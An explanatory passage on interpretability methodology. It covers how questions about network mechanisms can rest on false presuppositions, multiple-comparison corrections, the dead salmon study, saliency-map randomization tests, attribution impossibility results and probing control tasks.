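# Interpretability questions that assume the mechanism they ask about

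## What a question about a mechanism takes for granted

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program performs well. No programmer writes the steps a trained network uses to add two numbers or tell an angry film review from a happy one, so researchers have to look for those steps afterwards. They ask which part of the network does the adding, where it stores a particular fact, or why it rejected one loan application and approved another.

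The question "Which part of the network does the adding?" assumes that some part does. If the adding is spread across the whole network, or if the network has memorised a table of sums and never adds, any part a researcher names is a wrong answer. Philosophers and logicians have long studied questions that rest on false assumptions, and their vocabulary applies to questions about neural networks with little change.

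### Presuppositions and rejected questions

A question is usually said to presuppose a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have any true answer. This definition comes from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. A direct answer supplies exactly the information requested. A corrective answer instead denies a presupposition, and most theorists do not count it as direct.

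"How old is the king of France?" has direct answers such as "He is forty" and "He is forty-one". They all imply that France has a king, so none is true, and the right reply is to correct that assumption. Philosophers more often discuss the sentence "The king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held that it is false. P. F. Strawson, as PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* summarizes his view, held that it presupposes a king without asserting that there is one, and so may be neither true nor false. On either view, no direct answer to the question about the king's age is true. Most questions about mechanisms are similar, in that every direct answer implies that the mechanism exists.

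A loaded question puts pressure on the person answering. The standard example is "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" *Questioning the fallacy of many questions* (Pilgram and Polcar, 2007) points out that "yes" and "no" both commit the respondent to having beaten their spouse. An innocent person can protest, but software that can only print the name of a component can't report that the question's assumption is false.

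Questions that begin with "why" need a more detailed analysis. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which he divides into three parts. The topic is the statement to explain, for instance that a conductor in a power station is warped. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. The asker may want to know why this conductor warped and not that one, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason counts as an answer, such as the events leading up to the warping, the magnetic field that made it possible, or the function a warped conductor serves. Because the contrast class and relevance relation can vary, two people can ask different questions in the same words.

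On this account, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in the contrast class is true, and that at least one statement of the relevant sort is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last condition with paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis, paresis develops at random among such people, and only John gets it. Nothing made John more likely to get it than the other nine, so "Why John and not them?" has no answer and should be rejected. "Why John and not Bill and Sarah?" is easy to answer if Bill and Sarah never had syphilis.

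For van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if what the asker already accepts implies that its topic is true and its alternatives are false. The asker need not accept that a relevant reason exists, as long as nothing they accept rules one out. *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, by Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb, sets a stricter rule for questions of every kind, on which it is rational to wonder about a question only if one's information establishes that it has a true direct answer. By that standard, nobody should wonder which circuit does the adding before showing that some circuit does. This looks too demanding for a young science, where people often learn that a thing exists by finding out where it is, and the paper itself presents its preferred version of the rule as an ideal that people violate all the time. In practice, the two rules call for much the same experiment, because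 the stricter one requires researchers to establish first that the mechanism exists, and the looser one still requires them to treat "none" as a possible result.

Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, treats rejection as a distinct attitude. To reject a question is to treat it as if it had no true direct answer. Most people who hear the question "How do bananas fly?" deny that bananas fly, so they neither believe that bananas flap their wings nor are undecided between flapping and gliding. An undecided person thinks that one of the answers may well be true but cannot tell which, while a person who rejects the question rules them all out. Reports of experiments often blur the difference between "We could not determine which circuit computes the sum", which expresses indecision, and "No circuit of this kind computes the sum", which is a rejection and needs its own evidence.

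Rosa adds that a person can reject a question without thinking that any of its presuppositions is false. If Jack is borderline bald, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he is bald. There may likewise be no fact of the matter about whether a component with a small effect belongs to a circuit, since effects come in degrees and the researcher picks the cut-off. A sentence can also fail to express a definite question because a key word is ambiguous. "Where does the model store this fact?" may fail in this way until someone specifies what counts as storing it.

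### Existence, uniqueness and use

Interpretability researchers use a fairly small set of methods. These methods work from *activations*, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A *neuron* is one of those numbers, tracked across inputs. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to read some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Attribution* scores each part of the input, or each component of the network, by how much it contributed to the output. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to label the entries. Some tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary words.

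Other methods interfere with the computation. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Researchers use both to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. They measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

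Every direct answer to "Which circuit computes the sum?" has the form "This circuit computes the sum". Anyone who gives one accepts that such a circuit exists, that there is only one, and that the model relies on it to produce sums. These presuppositions of existence, uniqueness and use can fail separately.

The assumption that a network uses a piece of information can be false even when the information is present. A probe may read the sum from some layer with high accuracy although no later layer uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical foundations, distinguishes four kinds of failure in interpretability research, one of which is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Its example is a researcher who measures whether a property can be read from a network and reports that the network computes it.

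A behaviour may not have a unique mechanism, or the evidence may not single one out. A network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, which is called overdetermination. Ablation can then be misleading, because when the researcher removes one pathway, another compensates and the output hardly changes. Alternatively, the network may have a single mechanism, but the experiments so far fit several incompatible descriptions of it equally well. The mechanism is then not identifiable from that evidence. Repeating the same experiments with more precision will not fix this, but experiments for which the descriptions predict different results might.

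Some researchers are willing to give up uniqueness. On a pragmatic view, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares, an explanation is a useful simplified model, and no single one is correct, though some are better than others for a given purpose. This view is reasonable, but the difficulty remains. An engineer who wants to remove a fault needs to know which component to change, and has to guess if two equally good explanations point to different components. A realist, who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm, is no better off, because the evidence still has to single out that algorithm.

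"Why did the model decide Y?" also has the presuppositions van Fraassen describes. Suppose a model refuses a loan. The contrast might be with approving the same application, or with approving a neighbour who has the same income. The questioner might be looking for a feature of the application that moved the score, a pattern in the training data, or a consideration that the model represented and acted on. There can be a good answer about features but none about considerations, because nothing in the computation counts as a consideration. An attribution method scores features, so a reader who takes the top-scoring feature for the model's reason is using an answer about features to answer a question about considerations.

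The paresis case has a close counterpart in language models, which typically assign a probability to every possible next word and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "no" each had a probability of 0.49 and the draw produced "yes". Nothing in the model made "yes" more likely than "no", so we should reject the question "Why 'yes' rather than 'no'?" We can still ask "Why 'yes' rather than 'banana'?", because the model gave "banana" a probability of at most 0.02.

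### Why a method returns an answer anyway

A false presupposition would do little harm if the methods came back empty whenever they met one. Mostly they do not, because of the way they choose an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a form that covers probes, circuits and several other methods. The researcher picks a class of admissible explanations, such as all linear probes on a layer or all subsets of the network's components. The researcher also picks a range of queries about the network ("what would it output if this activation were zero?"), with a probability for each, and a measure of error. Every candidate explanation $e$ then has an average error:

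$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of queries, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to the query $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the candidate predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The method estimates this error for each candidate from a finite sample and returns the candidate with the lowest estimate.

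A finite class always has a best-scoring candidate, even when none of its candidates is good. A network with 100 components has 2<sup>100</sup> subsets, more than 10<sup>30</sup>. One of them will be the most faithful circuit for addition, and the same is true for a list of prompts that have nothing in common. The whole network is one of the subsets and reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, which is why researchers also want the circuit to be small. An infinite class may have no best candidate, but in practice there is still a result to report, because training a probe has to stop at some point and leaves a set of weights.

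The lowest error is still informative if the researcher looks at it. If even the best candidate predicts the network badly, the class contains no good explanation, which casts doubt on whether the mechanism exists. A tie or near tie between incompatible candidates undermines the assumption that the mechanism is unique. Whether the score can test that the network uses the mechanism depends on which queries were scored. A probe's accuracy, for example, measures only what a classifier can read from the activations, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the model relies on the property.

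How low an error must be to mean anything depends on how low an error chance can produce, which is lower than intuition suggests. Suppose a researcher records 10,000 neurons over 300 inputs. Every activation is a random number, and a coin toss decides whether each input is labelled "positive" or "negative", so no neuron has anything to do with the label. The researcher computes each neuron's correlation with the label and a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a correlation at least that strong.

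With 300 inputs, any correlation beyond about 0.11 in either direction has a p-value below 0.05. About one neuron in twenty will pass that threshold by chance, or about 500 out of 10,000. The largest correlation will be about 0.23, and its p-value, taken alone, is below one in ten thousand. Someone who asked "Which neuron represents the label?" would seem to have a strong answer, but that neuron's correlation would fall to around zero on 300 new inputs.

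The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.000005, so a neuron needs a correlation of about 0.26 to pass. No neuron will pass in roughly nineteen out of twenty repetitions of the experiment.

### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did, and on a larger scale. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one. *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* gives the example of a standard template with 902,629 voxels, about 45,000 of which would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance.

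In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations. Each photograph was shown for ten seconds, followed by twelve seconds of rest. They asked the salmon to determine what emotion each person was experiencing, then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

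Running 8,064 voxel tests at a one-in-a-thousand threshold produces about eight false positives, even if the voxels are independent. But neighbouring voxels share noise, and the usual smoothing of the image makes them more alike, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. Many researchers at the time relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size to guard against error, and the salmon study showed that these give little protection.

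Bennett's team repeated the test with two kinds of correction. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the probability of even one false positive across all the tests. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No active voxels remained under either correction, even with the limit relaxed to 0.25. With correction, the analysis could show that no region responds, which in practice it could not do before. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that only 193 of the 260 relevant articles *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons.

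The same journal version acknowledges that correction has limits. It reduces statistical power. The Bonferroni method in particular treats correlated voxels as separate tests, so its threshold is stricter than necessary and can cause real effects to be missed. Correction also doesn't help a researcher who selects voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reports the strength of that correlation from the same data.

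Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that the salmon study's only message was that analysts should correct for multiple comparisons. People outside brain imaging often cite it as proof that the scans are worthless. Taylor and colleagues blame this misreading partly on the study's only figure, which shows the active voxels before correction but not their disappearance afterwards. They also warn that noise can occasionally survive every correction, and that a voxel below the threshold may still reflect a real effect.

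*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights set to random values so that it has learned nothing about language. The experiment feeds the model 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates each review's sentiment with the main directions of variation in each layer. Without correction, some of these correlations pass p < 0.05. The paper treats this as the easy case, because a correction removes them. But a network with random weights still transforms its input, so its activations carry real information about the sentence. Correlations based on that information may beat chance by a wide margin and survive any correction. Only a comparison with networks known to lack the mechanism can expose this kind of false finding.

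### Absent, different or out of reach

A search that finds no mechanism, or only a mediocre candidate, has three possible explanations. The network may have no mechanism for the task, it may have a kind of mechanism that the search did not cover, or it may have the mechanism sought but the method was too weak to detect it.

Weakness is the easiest to quantify. If one of the 10,000 neurons truly tracks the label, with a correlation of 0.2, it would clear the corrected threshold of 0.26 only about one time in seven over 300 inputs. The rest of the time, the researcher would see the same result as from pure noise. With 3,000 inputs, the neuron would almost always pass. Overdetermination can also hide a mechanism, since ablating one of two sufficient pathways may change nothing. More inputs do not help in that case, so the researcher has to ablate both pathways together.

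A search for one kind of mechanism can miss another kind, however large the search. Suppose that two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, equally often and independently, and that the label is positive exactly when they agree. Together the two neurons determine the label, but each alone has zero correlation with it, so searching neuron by neuron would find nothing, however many inputs were used. A linear probe on the pair would also fail, but a probe that can multiply the two activations would succeed every time. The question "Which neuron represents the label?" is therefore mistaken, because no single neuron does. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the network holds no information about the label.

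No test result occurs only when a mechanism is absent. In the coin-toss example, neither more inputs nor a more flexible probe would reveal anything that held on fresh data, but a researcher can try only a limited number of sample sizes and classes of explanation. A claim that no such mechanism exists can therefore cover only a stated class of explanations, and only effects large enough that the method has been shown to detect them. For example, 3,000 inputs can support the finding that no single neuron correlates with the label at 0.2 or more, but not the much broader claim that the network does not represent the label.

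## Saliency maps drawn for networks with random weights

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a picture, with the brightest colors on the pixels that have the highest attribution scores. People use it to answer questions such as "Which pixels made the network call this a bird?" Anyone who asks that question assumes the network has learned something about birds. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what trained image classifiers had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. When they redrew the maps, some hardly changed.

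### Three ways to score a pixel

An image classifier turns a list of pixel values $x$ into a score $S(x)$ for each class, such as "bird". The simplest map is the gradient of that score:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in a gradient map is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. These maps tend to look grainy, and many later methods are meant to produce cleaner ones.

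Guided backpropagation alters the way software computes the gradient. That computation runs backwards from the class score, through the layers, to the pixels. Most of the units on the way are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any unit whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also stops any signal that is itself negative:

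$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the unit's activation, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and $R^l$ is the signal that is passed down. Each bracketed condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp and show the outlines of objects.

Integrated gradients compares the picture with a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the picture, then multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that pixel changed:

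$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Gradient × input, a related method that requires less computation, multiplies the ordinary gradient by the pixel values. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

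The main experiment used Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. Adebayo and colleagues randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting next to the output and working back to the input, and compared the saliency map at each step with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

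Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as layers were randomized, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. A viewer could still make out the bird after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

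In the second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until their answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorizing, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Integrated gradients and gradient × input changed sign in places but kept the shape of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken their maps for legitimate ones.

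The result for integrated gradients had already been disputed. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random networks produce maps visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the numerical similarity to its decisions to include black pixels and to discard the signs of the scores. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, like the baseline, so integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly zero in any network. These shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers. Keeping the signs lowered it to zero. Sundararajan and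 Taly concluded only that this evidence had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy.

Most of what survives randomization, then, is the input image, which enters the map through the factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed that factor and found that the maps from random networks were only about half as similar to the originals.

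The architecture also contributes to the map. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a network with a single such layer, the gradient at each pixel depends only on the filter and on which neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient doesn't change. The pattern of active units differs at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly like those from guided backpropagation. People also look for edges when they recognise objects, so a map of edges seems to confirm what they expected. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe such methods as having "provided the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true.

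*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives another reason why guided backpropagation and several similar methods fail. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes the class score backwards from layer to layer. Some of its rules amount to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed pattern. Changing the signal from the upper layers then changes only the brightness of the saliency map. Of the modified forms of backpropagation tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this problem and passed.

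### A complete account of a function that learned nothing

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Completeness also holds for random functions, so it doesn't guarantee the quality of the scores.

Suppose a random number generator supplies the weights 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, which define the function

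$$f(x) = 0.7x_1 - 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Take the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The gradient is the same at every point between them, so the three scores are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1. They sum to 0.6, which is exactly $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. Every bit of the output has a source, and a chart of the scores would show that the first feature mattered most. (Adebayo and colleagues give half these values for a linear model, which is a slip, since the halved scores would add up to only 0.3.)

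The same holds for any function smooth enough to integrate. Adding up the scores gives the total change in the output along the line from baseline to input:

$$\sum_i E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))\, d\alpha = S(x) - S(\bar{x})$$

This derivation does not depend on training. The scores are correct, since the first feature did add 0.7 to the output, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the model has learned to rely on that feature for a reason.

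A complete method can return all zeros only if the input and the baseline get the same output. This happened when *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of an image by altering them and watching the output, to a fully randomized ResNet-50. The output no longer depended on the patches, and both methods returned a flat map. Integrated gradients can show a similar effect. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of its scores approached zero as they randomized the weights, but the usual display hides this by stretching every map to the full range of brightness.

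### The impossibility theorem

Even for a trained model, completeness limits what we can learn from the scores. Suppose a bank's model uses only income to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. The estimate is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.6 at the applicant's income, so any complete method must give income a score of 0.4. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise the estimate. At the applicant's income, the estimate may still be rising, or it may be falling after an earlier peak, and the score is 0.4 in both cases.

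Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a widely used family of methods that includes KernelSHAP and takes its scoring rule from game theory.

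The theorem also requires that, for any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and follow connected straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can meet this requirement. The feature must also be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the region of interest, as a black image normally does.

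Now let a user choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

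$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then changes the function further away to give the attribution any desired value. A model whose output rises near the input can therefore have the same attribution scores as one whose output falls, so no rule based on the scores can tell them apart better than a fair coin toss.

Bilodeau and colleagues found this problem outside the worst case, in both simple functions and trained networks. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive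 to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

Users can still answer some questions about a model despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it exactly. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient reliably detects whether the feature matters. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how steeply a model's output can change, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check whether it responds to ten pixels of a watermark. The check would have no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A direct test can also find that the model ignores the watermark, because the user has specified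 in advance what would count as a response.

### The dispute over the randomization test

Critics of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they question whether the paper's experiments measured that dependence properly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should attend to the digit, and a random network may highlight it merely because nothing else is there, so two similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test by highlighting only the espresso for the trained network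 and both halves for a random one.

So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But if a random network would have produced much the same map of an ordinary photograph, the map is no evidence that the trained network learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that methods may pass the test too easily for it to help anyone choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the regions that each saliency map marked as important. Guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the effect on the network's output much better than gradients or integrated gradients did, but the randomization test had ranked gradients and integrated gradients higher. One cause of this contradiction is that gradient maps are noisy. Two maps of pure noise are uncorrelated, so a method that returned only noise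 would get a nearly perfect score for changing when the weights are randomized.

The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves part of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong activations in the lower layers will probably still dominate the output. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, the class scores after randomizing one layer still correlate with the original scores. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

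This objection is strongest for partial randomization. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same map when every layer of Inception v3 was random.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their Efficient Model Parameter Randomisation Test randomizes the whole network at once and measures the relative increase in the map's complexity,

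$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map from the trained network, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread over the available values. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods tested was consistently the best, and none became as disordered as random scores. The repair has a weakness of its own, because it rewards disorder. A flat map has zero entropy, so it would get the lowest possible score, −1, even when the network's output really does ignore the picture.

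### Current methods and language models

Recent results are mixed and depend on the measure used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and found that maps from a variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Binder's objection applies, since most of the network was intact. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all of a medical image classifier. The maps built into that model kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between their top tenth of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Every method that *GeoXplain* (2026) tried on Aurora, a weather forecasting model, passed the test, and the strength of the maps fell almost to zero under full randomization.

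For text, the most direct evidence comes from Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who trained BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then randomized it. Integrated gradients passed the test, with a median similarity near zero between the scores before and after randomization. Language models represent each token (a word or word fragment) as a long list of numbers with no visual layout, and positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added up over that list, so no misleading outline of the input remains. But the random network still had a score for every token, and a reader who saw only those scores would have had no originals to compare them with.

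Work on larger models relies heavily on a different test, which deletes parts of the text and measures the effect on the output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deleted sentences in order of their scores, and its method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes deletion among its tests of six models. A good result shows that the scores match the model's behaviour under deletion. It is no evidence that the model learned anything about the text, because deleting words also changes the output of a network with random weights, and a method could do well on that network too.

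Deleting words can also give misleading results for a trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a model trained on text without gaps may react to the gap itself rather than to the loss of the word. It also criticizes gradients because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about larger ones. Its remedy is to include masked text in training so that the model learns to handle missing words.

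## Probes that succeed without a mechanism

Unlike a saliency map, a probe can be scored for accuracy. If a probe can tell from a network's activations whether each word in a new sentence is a noun, a verb or something else, the activations contain information about parts of speech. Researchers have often inferred from this that the network computed the parts of speech and that it uses them. Neither conclusion follows, because the probe may have learned to compute parts of speech itself, the input words may already have carried the information, and the network may not use it.

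### Control tasks

Early probing studies mostly used linear classifiers. By 2019, multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with at least one hidden layer, were just as popular, partly because a network might encode a property in a form that no linear classifier can detect. But a more powerful probe's results are harder to interpret, because a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the activations, as long as they determine the input words.

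Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, roughly in the proportions found in real text. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", the right answer for every occurrence of "dog" was "adverb". Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

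They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A perceptron with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so nearly all the accuracy gained from the extra capacity was on random tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of perceptron did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, hardly improved selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 on parts of speech with almost no loss of accuracy.

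Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors as input. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6, because words are harder to identify from that layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe there has to rely more on something the model computed from context.

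The same figures show that high selectivity does not prove that a network has learned a mechanism. The untrained network's 20.6 must have come from the word vectors, since its own layers had learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, and that may still be true.

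Low selectivity can mislead too. The method assumes that activations contain no information about the random tags, and so attributes any success on the control task to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, which activations do encode. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how easily words can be identified from the activations, as well as how much the probe can memorize.

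Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

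### Properties the network does not need

A probe that passes these controls has found real information in the activations, but the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created cases where a property could not help the network. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help separate the three answers. They then trained a probe to read tense from the network's sentence vectors, using a separate set of sentences in both tenses.

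For one of the recurrent networks, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network was trained only on past-tense text and 82.9% accurate when it was trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar when the probe tested whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The probe could not have succeeded by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences.

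Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same network from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and accuracy again barely depended on whether tense had varied during training.

They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings, but never as the first letter, so it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect well above chance whether a string contained a *c*. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps details of its input that the task doesn't require.

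Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A network can't use information that is missing from its activations, but the activations can easily contain information that the network doesn't use.

### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

Testing for use requires an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could then predict words. Their procedure starts by training a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W_1$, to predict the property. It then applies a projection $P_1$ that deletes every direction the classifier used, so that for any activation $h$

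$$W_1 P_1 h = 0$$

A second classifier trained on what remains may find other directions that carry the same property, and the procedure deletes those too. It stops when a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions can harm a model regardless of what the directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with its activations intact. The score is so high because the input in this experiment included the word to be predicted.

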